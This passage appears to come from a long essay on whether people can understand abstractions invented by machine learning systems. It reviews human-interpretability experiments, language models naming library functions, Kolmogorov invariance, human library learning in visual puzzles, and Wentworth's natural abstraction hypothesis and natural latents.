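Other experiments suggest that a new label can even slow readers down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to check meals or medicines for fictional aliens against written rules, so that nobody's prior knowledge would help. A rule might be that when an alien is calm, or when it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants spices, or vegetables with grains.

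In one pair of experiments, 62 people read rules about meals and 55 read rules about medicines. Some combinations of conditions appeared more than once in the rules. The researchers either wrote each combination out in full every time or defined it once on a separate line, named it, and used the name afterwards. They expected the second format, which resembles a small library, to be faster to read.

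People took about eight seconds longer to answer correctly in the meal task, and 13 seconds longer in the medicine task, when the combinations were defined separately. Each additional combination, in either format, added about six seconds. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts could add around 20 seconds in total, compared with about ten for longer rules. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of these comparisons. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had already reported delays of about 12 and 15 seconds from separate definitions.

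The setting was unfavourable to names, however, because each name appeared only twice in a set of rules and every question concerned a different alien. People had no reason to remember what a name meant. An abstraction in a learned library recurs across many programs, so learning it could become worthwhile over time. The experiments measure the effort of understanding a concept for the first time, which someone opening an unfamiliar library would have to make at every layer.

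### Rules for a chemistry that does not exist

In the first Osnabrück experiment, the students already knew every concept. For the second, Muggleton and colleagues used the fictitious chemistry, whose two basic relations are the reactions q1 and q2. They asked 43 undergraduates to imagine working in a laboratory. The students received 21 observations, such as q2(ac, ag), which means that reaction q2 turns substance ac into ag. They also received ten test results, half of them positive, on whether particular pairs of substances were "exothermic".

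The hidden rule counts a pair as exothermic only if exactly two reactions in a row, of either kind, lead from one to the other. The pair ac and an, for example, was exothermic because reaction q2 leads from ac to ag and q1 leads from ag to an. The pair aj and ap was not exothermic, although q1 leads directly from one to the other.

Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, found this rule from the examples and expressed it as four clauses, one for each combination of two reactions. Of the 22 students whom the researchers asked to work out the rule, 13 wrote down an attempt and only one got it right. Many of the other attempts were too specific, such as a single clause that allowed only q2 followed by q1.

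These students then answered seven questions, saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. Excluding the student who had already solved the problem, their average score rose from 1.76 to 5.24. A second group of 21 students did an unrelated task, then went straight to the rules, and averaged 4.33. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant.

Comparing 1.76 with 4.33 is fairer than comparing the first group's two scores, because that group had already practised on the questions by the time it saw the rules. By either comparison, the rules helped a great deal. The score of 1.76 is lower than guessing would produce, probably because students could answer "don't know". The rules helped even though nobody could know what the primitives q1 and q2 do in a chemistry that doesn't exist. The word "exothermic" didn't help either, because it normally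 refers to the release of heat and nothing in the rules concerns heat.

King notes that people could apply a definition to new cases when they could not reliably infer it from examples. That is accurate but easy to overinterpret, because the definition of "exothermic" has the same logical structure as that of "grandparent". The students had a good background in Prolog, and family relations are a standard example in Prolog courses. Some of them may have recognised a familiar pattern in the rules, even if they had missed it in the data.

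More importantly, the rules contained no invented abstractions. All four clauses refer directly to q1 and q2, so the students never had to look up an intermediate label. A version with an invented predicate for "either reaction" would have taken 21 symbols instead of 36, but the researchers didn't test it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a short machine-learned definition in an unfamiliar setting, but not how well they would do with definitions that rest on other invented predicates.

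### When explanations make people worse

Applying a rule to a pair of substances takes one decision. Games are harder because a player has to think about what happens after the next move. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) studied whether machine-learned rules could teach people to play noughts and crosses. The rules had no consistent effect in the first three trials, which the researchers attributed partly to adults already knowing the game and partly to the explanations being complex.

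They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines of a noughts-and-crosses board, but a player can't see them as lines.

The system that learned the strategy, MIPlain, had one important concept from the start, which the researchers also taught to the participants. A pair is two of a player's marks in a winning combination whose third space is empty, or in other words a threat to win on the next turn. In plain language, MIPlain's rules were:

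- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

The rule for two moves works because the opponent can block only one of the threats. The rule for three moves uses the rule for two moves, so a reader has to expand it.

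Ai and colleagues recruited 90 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They compared two groups of 29 people whose initial scores were close to average. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on further positions and then played 15 rotated or reflected versions of the first set. During training, both groups learned which of two moves was correct, and one group also saw text and pictures explaining why. The researchers had translated these explanations from MIPlain's rules with some manual adjustment. Language models proved inadequate for this translation in the later *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*.

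In positions that a player could win in two moves, the group with explanations did better after training (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, there was no difference. For wins in three, the groups started level, but the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005) and ended up below the group that only practised, even though the explanation was correct.

The researchers also asked some participants to describe their strategies. Among the online participants who had seen explanations, few could repeat them, even where the explanation had improved people's play. Only two of their 37 descriptions of the two-move strategy were complete and clear by the researchers' standard, and none of their descriptions of the three-move strategy met it.

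### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai and colleagues proposed that a machine-learned explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two bounds. This refines Donald Michie's earlier idea of a "human window" of programs that strike the right balance between how much a person must store in memory and how much they must compute.

The first bound concerns length. The researchers assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, and that an explanation does harm if the number of possibilities is too large for them. For a program P and a group of people H, they put the limit at

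$$B(P,H) = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can comprehend, p is the number of predicates, m is the number of templates that a clause may follow, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula reduces to 32^n, and each additional clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32.

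Ai and colleagues estimated from the written descriptions that the online participants could manage up to two clauses (1,024 possibilities) and a group of university students up to four (about a million). The rule for winning in three moves expands to seven clauses (about 34 billion). On their account, people remember part of such a rule and play by that incomplete version.

The second bound concerns working memory. An explanation helps only if following it takes less mental effort than solving the problem with the basic rules alone. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by listing every expression a computer would evaluate and counting the symbols. For example, a computer might be asked which board can follow from a given board. The first expression has 12 symbols, with one for the word "move", ten for the board (a label and nine squares) and one for the unknown next board. Once the next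 board is known, the expression has 21 symbols. The final "true" adds one more, so the total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34.

By this measure, the concept of a pair saves a lot of effort. A player who wants to win in two moves can count threats on a single board instead of imagining each of the opponent's replies and checking that a winning move remains. The explanation for a win in one move saves no effort because it is the same as the basic rule, and it showed no benefit in the experiment.

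This makes the cognitive window useful for thinking about invented abstractions, which can reduce the reader's work as well as shorten the text. But the evidence for its exact position is thin. The researchers estimated the two-clause and four-clause limits from the same results the limits are supposed to explain. The four-clause figure comes from 13 students, and a comparison of seven who had explanations with two who did not was inconclusive. Muggleton and a co-author had earlier limited machine-learned chess rules to between five and nine clauses per definition, based on a well-known estimate of short-term memory, so there is no agreed number.

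The limits also apply to brief study, since the whole session lasted about an hour. People can get past four clauses, or nobody could learn measure theory. The Island Game suggests that a reader who meets all the layers at once may be better off without them.

### Learning the layers in order

Ai and colleagues suggested breaking complicated explanations into smaller parts, and some of them later tested a version of this idea. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to sort objects with the help of a simpler operation, merging, which combines two lists that are already in order. Merging repeatedly takes the smaller of the two lists' first items until one list is empty, then adds the rest of the other. Merge sort orders a whole list by merging single items into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on.

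A learning system based on Metagol produced definitions of merging and sorting. Its definition of sorting had three clauses if it had learned merging first and five if it had not. The researchers predicted that people would also benefit from learning merging first, because a shorter definition leaves fewer possibilities to search.

To stop participants from relying on their knowledge of numbers, the researchers replaced the numbers with pictures of fruit whose weights were hidden. Participants could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored near the average on a test of abstract reasoning. There were four groups of about 20: two learned merging before sorting, and two learned sorting first. Within each pair, one group saw explanations of merging drawn from the machine's rules, and the other saw only whether its answers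 were right.

People who learned merging before sorting did better in the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. The researchers had expected this for merging, because the machine's definition takes at least as much work as the obvious method, but they had hoped the explanations would improve sorting.

Part of the effect of order may simply reflect how recently people had practised sorting. Everyone took the sorting test at the end. People who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had done the merging lessons in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson's position can affect how well people remember it, and their design can't fully separate this from the benefit of learning the simpler concept first.

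They also tried to identify each person's sorting method by matching the pairs of fruit the person weighed to the comparisons that known algorithms make. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from two of 20 in training to nine in the test. Among those who learned merging first with explanations, the increase was in quicksort instead, from seven to 13. Quicksort also divides a list into parts but doesn't merge them, so these people had not simply copied the procedure in the explanation. Their quicksort-like attempts scored better than their other attempts (0.83 against 0.73, where 1 is a perfect order). The researchers tested several strategies in each group and reported the most distinct changes, so these results are more tentative than the result for order.

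If learning the parts first does help, a teacher could use a learned library to put lessons in a sensible order without understanding the domain, because the library records which inventions depend on which others. The trials so far give little evidence of how far people could get this way, since none took participants through more than about two layers of invention. DreamCoder's function for finding the nth largest number already has four.

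## Names and explanations written by language models

DreamCoder gives the abstractions it invents arbitrary labels such as f3, so readers have to find their own phrase for each one, such as "the nth largest number". A language model can suggest a name and a line of documentation from an abstraction's definition and a few examples of its use. If the names were reliable, a reader could skip most of the layers underneath. But the models learned their words from people, so they may struggle to name an abstraction that nobody has named before, which is when a reader most needs help.

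### How AutoDoc names a library

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to library learning. The system solves tasks with a language model and a conventional program search, then uses Stitch to extract shared code. In a final step called AutoDoc, a language model names the new functions one at a time.

One set of tasks involved editing text. Stitch noticed that many solutions contained the same expression and stored it:

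```
fn_42 = 'a' or 'e' or 'i' or 'o' or 'u'
```

AutoDoc prompted a language model with the definition of fn_42 and several solved tasks that used it, to get a readable name and description. The model named the function "vowel_regex" (a regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for matching text). AutoDoc used each new name in later prompts, which made later definitions easier to read. For example, the definition of fn_51 then contained "not vowel_regex" instead of "not fn_42", and the model named that function "replace_consonant_with_substring".

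The names were also meant to help the system itself, because a language model has to read the library in order to use it. Grand and colleagues measured this by running the language model without the conventional search. The average share of test tasks it solved over three runs was:

| Tasks | No library | Library with labels like fn_42 | Library with AutoDoc names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
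| Reasoning about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Drawing | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Adding a library with arbitrary labels made the model worse at all three kinds of task. The researchers suspected that the labels worked like code obfuscation, in which programmers scramble names to make a program hard to read. Adding names raised the score by 9.7 points for text editing and 2.3 for scenes, and made no difference for drawing. Only the text-editing gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it made up for less than half of the earlier loss. The complete system, which also used conventional search, had the highest average in all three domains.

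In the drawing library, the model gave two polygon-drawing functions names about moving and rotating in a loop, which describe how the code works but not what it draws. Naming functions in sequence also spread mistakes. The model correctly wrote that one polygon function changes an angle on each pass, then repeated the idea for a function where it was unclear which angle was meant. It also described a third function as doubling a length that stays constant. Grand and colleagues suggested adding a step to verify the documentation.

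Later systems have language models do more of the work. *LILO* relied on compression to decide what to store, whereas in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) the language model writes the abstractions and adds to the library as it encounters new environments. The researchers found that the model needed a few small examples to write abstractions that were neither too detailed nor too coarse. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model proposes a library's functions, programs them and writes the documentation. A second model then uses the library, seeing only the documentation.

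When the same model produces both a concept and its name, the two are more likely to match. But the library may then contain only concepts the model could already put into words.

### Why models reach for familiar words

The vowel example was easy because the five letters identify the concept and the solved tasks came with English descriptions. One description included an instruction for what to do "if there is vowel", so the model could have copied the word. In a domain without vocabulary, the task descriptions would not contain the right word.

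Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tested naming more directly by hiding the names of predicates in logic programs and asking seven language models to suggest replacements. On 16 predicates from basic arithmetic, the two best models each got 15 right and missed the one that means "is a divisor of". Three of the seven models suggested some version of "divisible" for it, which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but 12 is divisible by 3. One model suggested the correct name, and a panel of 14 people recognised it as the best, but the four language models that acted as judges did not.

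The judges made a different mistake with a program for finding the least common multiple of two numbers. One hidden predicate multiplied its inputs, but the judges preferred the name "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate" to "multiply". The longer name describes only where the program uses the predicate, so a reader who met it in another program would learn nothing from the name. Plausible names misled people too. Eight of the 14 gave full or partial credit to "ancestor" as a name for "parent".

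These programs dealt with common knowledge, and Gentili and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen similar code in training. Results were worse on a real collection of rules about chemical structures. The researchers hid 24 predicate names, nearly all of those in the rules, which left the models few names from which to work out the others. They judged the method unsuccessful there, but also considered the test unrealistic because it left almost no background knowledge. That objection is fair for known chemistry, but someone opening a library about a new domain could have equally little background knowledge.

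Even so, some of the suggestions were informative. For anthracene, a molecule with three benzene rings joined in a row, one model proposed "fused_aromatic_tricyclic_system_no_bridge". A short description like this may be the most anyone can expect when no single word exists, though it depends on existing chemical terms such as "aromatic".

The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably make fewer such errors. But even a stronger model has only existing words to choose from unless someone asks it to coin a new one. *From Abstraction to Action* (October 2026) describes a model falling back on something familiar. The model created three libraries, independently of one another, for describing patterns on a board. The libraries contained roughly the same abstractions, but one wrongly treated the board as a rectangular grid, and performance with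 that library was worse than with no library at all.

The choice of name also depends on what information the model is given. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (Gutierrez, Huchard et al., 2026) studies concepts that consist of a set of objects and the attributes they all share. In its small dataset about pizzas, concept CIng11 contains shallots, mushrooms, tomatoes and eggplants, which are all vegetarian and vegan. A model given the attributes might name the concept "vegan ingredients", while one given only the objects might name it "vegetables". Flour would fit the first name but not the second. When the researchers varied the information in the prompt, the suggested names changed. They recommend having domain experts validate the names, which isn't possible in a domain that nobody understands.

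### A name that is nearly right

Suppose a system analyses readings from an unfamiliar instrument and invents this function:

```
f23(l) = the largest number in l
         minus the first number in l
```

English has no everyday word for this quantity. A language model that relies mainly on examples might call it "range", which in statistics means the largest number minus the smallest. The two quantities are equal whenever a list starts with its smallest number. Most lists would do so if the instrument usually starts from rest.

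| Readings | f23 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| [2 5 9 4] | 7 | 7 |
| [0 8 4 7] | 8 | 8 |
| [1 1 6 3] | 5 | 5 |
| [5 2 9 4] | 4 | 7 |

A reader who trusts the name will be right about the first three lists and wrong about the fourth. Checking more lists from the same instrument is a weak test of the name. If nine lists in ten start with their smallest number, a reader who checks ten random lists has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finding no disagreement.

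A better test checks something that must be true if the name is correct. The range of a list doesn't depend on the order of its items, so reversing the list should leave the answer unchanged. Reversing [2 5 9 4] gives [4 9 5 2], and f23 falls from 7 to 5. This shows that "range" is the wrong name and that f23 depends on the order of the items.

A careful reader would notice the problem in a definition this short without any test. But people need names most for functions that are built on several layers of other invented functions, where few readers will check every line. If "range" appears in ten later definitions, the reader will misunderstand all ten in the same way.

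Similar problems affect the labels that language models write for features, which are patterns of activity inside neural networks. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that 92% of the labels it checked at least partly described the examples that activated the feature most strongly, but those labels did not reliably describe how the features behaved on other inputs.

### A trial of written explanations

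A full explanation could correct a misleading name by describing how the function works. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether language models can write explanations that teach people what a logic program has learned.

The task was to find the one faulty component, or gate, in an electrical circuit. Connecting extra power at a chosen point shows whether the fault lies before or after it, so the best test splits the possible locations as evenly as possible. If a fraction p of the locations falls in the smaller group, the expected information in bits is

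$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each answer by this measure, rescaled so that the best available test always earned 1.

An inductive logic programming system called Hopper learned the strategy in five steps. It first invented a predicate for whether all the power from one gate passes through another on its way to the lightbulb. It then used that predicate to divide the gates into two groups, counted each group, compared the possible splits and chose a test.

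Two language models trained on code described these programs in English, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation with intuitive names for the predicates. The researchers ran this pipeline on programs with meaningful predicate names and on programs with anonymous ones. Three language models then scored the pipeline's explanations above those from a single model given only anonymous programs, even when the pipeline's programs were anonymous too. They also scored the pipeline's explanations above the hand-crafted templates from the Island Game and sorting trials.

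The researchers reviewed the best-scoring quarter and picked one explanation for each of three lessons. Two of the three came from anonymous programs, so the models could work out correct explanations without the original names, at least for circuits, which their training had covered. High scores did not guarantee correctness. One explanation, written by a single model without the pipeline, was to count the gates before and after each test point. This method fails in circuits with branches, but the judges gave the explanation 8, 6 and 9.

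For the human trial, the researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the pipeline's explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then answered 15 questions about three domains where the same strategy works well: circuits, blocked water pipes, and searching an ordered list. The type of explanation had no significant effect in any domain (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

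The researchers also ran exploratory subgroup analyses. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, those given expert explanations scored higher on circuits than those given none (p = 0.046) and those given the pipeline's (p = 0.038). Those given the pipeline's explanations did no better than those given none (p = 0.75). Further splits by reading time and question difficulty showed a similar pattern, but with so many ways to divide 144 people, some differences could easily arise by chance.

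For the final lesson, the experts wrote three sentences telling readers to compare the sizes of the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The pipeline's version introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then explained how to apply each one. A name like "Optimal Test Finder" doesn't tell a reader how to find the optimal test. The researchers attribute the result to the length and complexity of the pipeline's text, which is consistent with the cognitive window. The trial can't show how much the names contributed, because the texts also differed in other ways.

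### Whether people can find the concept themselves

A language model can write a convincing name for a group of items that have nothing meaningful in common, and a judge that sees the name may imagine a connection. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. In August 2026 their company, Guide Labs, described a language model that makes its predictions partly through a list of 33,732 labelled concepts. To make the list, other language models tagged millions of passages of text, software grouped similar tags, and a language model named each group.

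To check these names, the researchers listed the words most strongly associated with each concept. They measured the association by "lift":

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The lift of word w for concept c is the word's frequency in passages about c divided by its frequency in all passages. A word with a frequency of 2% in one concept's passages and 0.1% overall has a lift of 20.

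In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts from across the library. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating across 303 responses was 3.52. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and rated 17% as incoherent or noisy.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know who or what had written each name, and nobody rated their own. The 1,025 ratings came out as follows:

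| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic name (8 ratings) | 1.62 |

People gave the language model's names a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for names that other people had written. The low scores for the wrong names show that raters weren't accepting every plausible phrase. The model's advantage was also larger for concepts with clearer word lists (about 0.5 points) than for those with the least coherent ones (0.22 points). Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was naming real patterns. This is reasonable evidence, although the model's names still scored slightly higher even for concepts where people had found little to recognise.

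This is a stronger test than asking people to approve a finished label, because the first group of people had to find the concept without help. But the concepts came from passages that people wrote and tags made of ordinary words, and the researchers had already discarded about 17,000 of 80,000 groups as incoherent. The study shows that language models are good at naming concepts that existing words can express. A concept that existing words can't express might have been discarded as incoherent, even if it was useful to a machine. Raters also judged whether a name fitted the words they were shown, not whether it would help them classify a new passage.

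### Coining words and scoring names

When no existing word fits, a language model could be more useful if it coined one, as Hewitt and colleagues propose for concepts inside neural networks. An entry for f23 might read:

```
blen(l): how far l rises above its first number
         (not the range)
  blen([2 5 9 4]) = 7
  blen([5 2 9 4]) = 4
  blen([4 9 5 2]) = 5
```

"Blen" has no familiar meaning that could mislead a reader. The definition gives what the function computes, and two of the three examples show where it differs from the nearest familiar concept. Language models can handle invented words. Gentili and colleagues reproduce a demonstration from 2020 in which a model learned that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, then used the word correctly in a sentence. People have to memorise a new word, which takes time, as Lage and colleagues found with newly defined terms.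 Coining words therefore makes most sense for functions that appear often.

Naming systems also need a way to reject bad names. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), a language model labels groups of words in context, then checks each label against the examples and can keep it, replace it or declare the group incoherent. The researchers still had to correct some labels and discard some groups by hand. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) judged labels by whether they picked out the right cluster. This test comes closer to measuring whether a name is useful, because a label such as "complex systems research" may describe a cluster accurately but fit a dozen others equally well.

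Researchers could score a name for an invented abstraction by how well it helps people predict what the abstraction does. Three groups would study the definition of f23, one under the name "range", another under "blen" and the third under "f23". Each group would then predict the function's output for new lists. Some of these lists, such as [5 2 9 4], should be ones where f23 and the most similar familiar function give different outputs. If the "range" group did worse than the "f23" group, the name "range" would be worse than no name. Researchers could mark the answers without understanding the function, because running it gives the correct outputs.

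## Whether machines and people settle on the same abstractions

A coined word such as "blen" is worth learning only if people have a use for the concept it names. They are more likely to have a use for a concept they would have formed themselves after enough work in the same domain. If f17 is such a concept, humans have not reached it yet, and it should come to feel ordinary with practice. Otherwise, people may learn to apply it correctly and still find it awkward to think with.

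The compression objective can't settle this by itself, because different libraries can shorten the same programs equally well.

### Two libraries for the same programs

Suppose a system has solved six problems about lists of numbers. Its primitives are sort (order the numbers from smallest to largest), reverse (turn the list around), rest (drop the first item), first and sum.

| Program | What it returns |
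|---|---|
| reverse(sort(l)) | the numbers from largest to smallest |
| first(reverse(sort(l))) | the largest number |
| first(rest(reverse(sort(l)))) | the second largest number |
| sum(rest(reverse(sort(l)))) | the sum of all but the largest number |
| rest(reverse(l)) | the list backwards, without its original last item |
| sum(rest(reverse(l))) | the sum of all but the last item |

If each function name and each l counts as one symbol, the programs take 24 symbols. The system could store either of these functions:

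```
f5(l) = reverse(sort(l))
f6(l) = rest(reverse(l))
```

Each pattern appears in four of the programs and saves one symbol each time, but its definition adds three. The total is 23 with either f5 or f6 alone, and storing both brings it back to 24.

Most people would probably choose f5, because they already sort things like test scores from largest to smallest. f6, which reverses a list and drops what was the last item, is just as easy to understand, but it is hard to think of a reason to name it. With f6 in the library, the program for the second largest number becomes first(f6(sort(l))), which is correct but odd.

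If a seventh problem asks for the second-to-last item, first(rest(reverse(l))), the total becomes 26 symbols with f6 and 27 with f5, so the system stores f6. A different seventh problem could have led it to store f5 instead. Since the system builds later inventions on earlier ones, a difference of one symbol at this stage could lead to libraries with little in common. Ties also occur in real experiments. Hernandez Cano and colleagues broke them at random when ranking reusable pieces and averaged the results.

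### The starting language and the invariance theorem

The choice also depends on the primitives. If the starting language had included a function for sorting from largest to smallest, four of the six programs would have been shorter from the beginning. No remaining pattern would have recurred often enough to save more code than its definition added, so the system would have invented nothing.

A well-known result about description length seems to offer a way out. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x in a programming language U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program in U that prints x. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at what mathematicians now call the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

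$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x that is longer than the V program only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, so c depends on the two languages but not on the data.

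For large amounts of data, the theorem implies that the choice of language makes little difference. If the longer interpreter takes 10,000 bits and the shortest description of the data takes a billion, the choice changes the length by at most 0.001%. But invented abstractions are usually small. If one definition takes 300 bits in U and another takes 400, a constant of 10,000 bits means the second could be shorter than the first in V.

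The theorem also concerns only the lengths of programs. Two programs can print the same data and have almost the same length but divide the work into completely different functions, as the programs built on f5 and f6 do. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so real systems use whatever short programs their search finds.

For a human reader, the machine's library corresponds to the interpreter. The library may be negligibly short compared with the data, but learning it could still take years.

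### Libraries that people built for themselves

Two studies from 2026 looked at which abstractions people store in an unfamiliar domain. Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, asked 30 people to rebuild 14 black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants started with a few basic shapes, such as a line and a diagonal, which they could add, subtract, overlap, invert and reflect. They could also save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later puzzles. Helpers appeared as small, unnamed pictures, so each person in effect built a private library.

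Participants solved 92.4% of the puzzles and saved 470 helpers in total. Some participants saved none, and one saved 35. The share of solution steps that used a helper rose from 21% in the first puzzle to 87% in the last. A search program without a library could solve only the first six puzzles within its computing limit.

People also came to agree on what to save. In the first seven puzzles, between 53% and 64% of those who made helpers saved the most common one. On four of the later puzzles, between 81% and 94% did. Some of this agreement came from the puzzles, because everyone was copying the same patterns in the same order and the helper was often just the finished pattern. The share of people who saved the pattern they had been asked to build rose from 51% in the first half of the experiment to 79% in the second.

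The number of candidate programs that a model had to consider when it could reuse its earlier solutions was a better predictor of how long people took (r = 0.82) than description length in the original primitives, which did not reliably predict it (r = −0.20).

Hernandez Cano and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then compared people's choices with machines' choices. Their first experiment appears to use the same data, since the number of puzzles, the participants' average age and the success rate all match. Most patterns in this sequence could be made by changing an earlier one, so saving finished patterns worked well. One model that stored the pieces that best compressed the solutions found so far did about as well as the participants.

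The second experiment made saving finished patterns less useful. Another 30 people built 16 patterns, which came in four groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden shape, which the researchers had combined with another shape in four ways: adding it, subtracting it, overlapping the two, and inverting the hidden shape before adding. Someone who noticed that every group used the same operations could guess what the next few patterns would need and save the hidden shape itself.

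The researchers measured how much each set of helpers would shorten the solutions to all 16 puzzles, including those still to come. People's helpers did better than those of the model that compressed past solutions, and better than functions written by the language model GPT-5.2, with or without a record of earlier puzzles. People's scores stayed close to those of a benchmark that chose helpers with knowledge of all 16 puzzles.

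Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions by anticipating future tasks, but the evidence has some weaknesses. The paper shows the gap in a graph without stating its size, and it gives the sample as 30 in the main text but 25 after exclusions in an appendix. The human score comes from the helpers that were most popular across all participants, which filters out individual mistakes, so the paper compares a group's combined choices with a single run of the compression model. The researchers ruled out some alternatives but did not test their own explanation directly, because they did not build a model that anticipates tasks.

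If the result holds, it is fairly encouraging for convergence. The benchmark applied the ordinary compression score to the whole sequence, so a machine that had seen more puzzles might have caught up with the participants. But it could have scored high without saving the same helpers they did, because different functions can compress equally well, as f5 and f6 show.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

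People and machines would have a stronger reason to agree if the world itself favoured some abstractions over others. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that it does in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation.

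The hypothesis is that for most physical systems a short summary contains everything that matters at a distance, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. If all three claims are true, f17 could be natural in the same sense as the gear's angle, and people who worked in the domain for long enough would then probably find it. It could also be like f6, a piece of code that happened to recur in the problems the system was given.

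In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader accepted that short summaries are useful but doubted that there is a single natural set of them, because cultures and rival scientific schools divide up the same subject differently even though all humans have similar brains. Another objected with the example of traditional Pacific navigators, who travel between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. Both groups were dealing with the same sea and sky, but explanation did not easily help them understand each other's abstractions.

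Wentworth replied that minds don't all have to use the same natural abstractions. A tribe on a tropical island, for example, may never need the concept of snow. He claimed that natural abstractions are separate from one another, so two people can't have intuitive concepts of snow that are almost but not exactly the same. This would make concepts easier to learn from examples, because there would be few similar ones to confuse with the right one. Near misses such as f23 and the range of a list should then be rare among natural abstractions, though a library can still contain unnatural ones.

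### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem about latents, which are variables that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly.

An unfamiliar machine might have two sensors, whose readings X₁ and X₂ are whole numbers from 1 to 4. At any moment, both readings are low (1 or 2) or both are high (3 or 4). Within each range, they vary independently. The latent Λ is the range, "low" or "high".

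This latent satisfies two conditions. The condition called mediation requires that Λ account for the whole connection between the readings:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Someone who already knows that the machine is in its low state learns nothing about one sensor by looking at the other. The other condition, redundancy, requires that either reading be enough to work out Λ:

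$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a natural latent if it can be learned from any of several parts of a system and if, once it is known, those parts provide almost no further information about one another. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large part of the gas gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, learning the details of one part provides almost no information about the details of a distant part.

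Now suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's:

$$\Lambda_A = g(\Lambda_B)$$

Bob's latent contains all the information that the two readings share, because it accounts for their whole connection. Alice's latent can be worked out from either reading alone, so it is part of that shared information. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

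For instance, Alice might think in terms of low and high, while Bob uses the exact reading of the first sensor. Bob's latent also satisfies mediation but contains unnecessary detail. He can translate it into Alice's by replacing 1 and 2 with "low" and 3 and 4 with "high". Alice can't translate hers into Bob's, because she can't know from "low" whether the reading was 1 or 2. If both latents are natural, translation works both ways, and the agents differ only in their labels.

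Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ alone or X₂ alone as his latent. To guarantee a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent she can compute from either reading alone, which is the redundancy condition.

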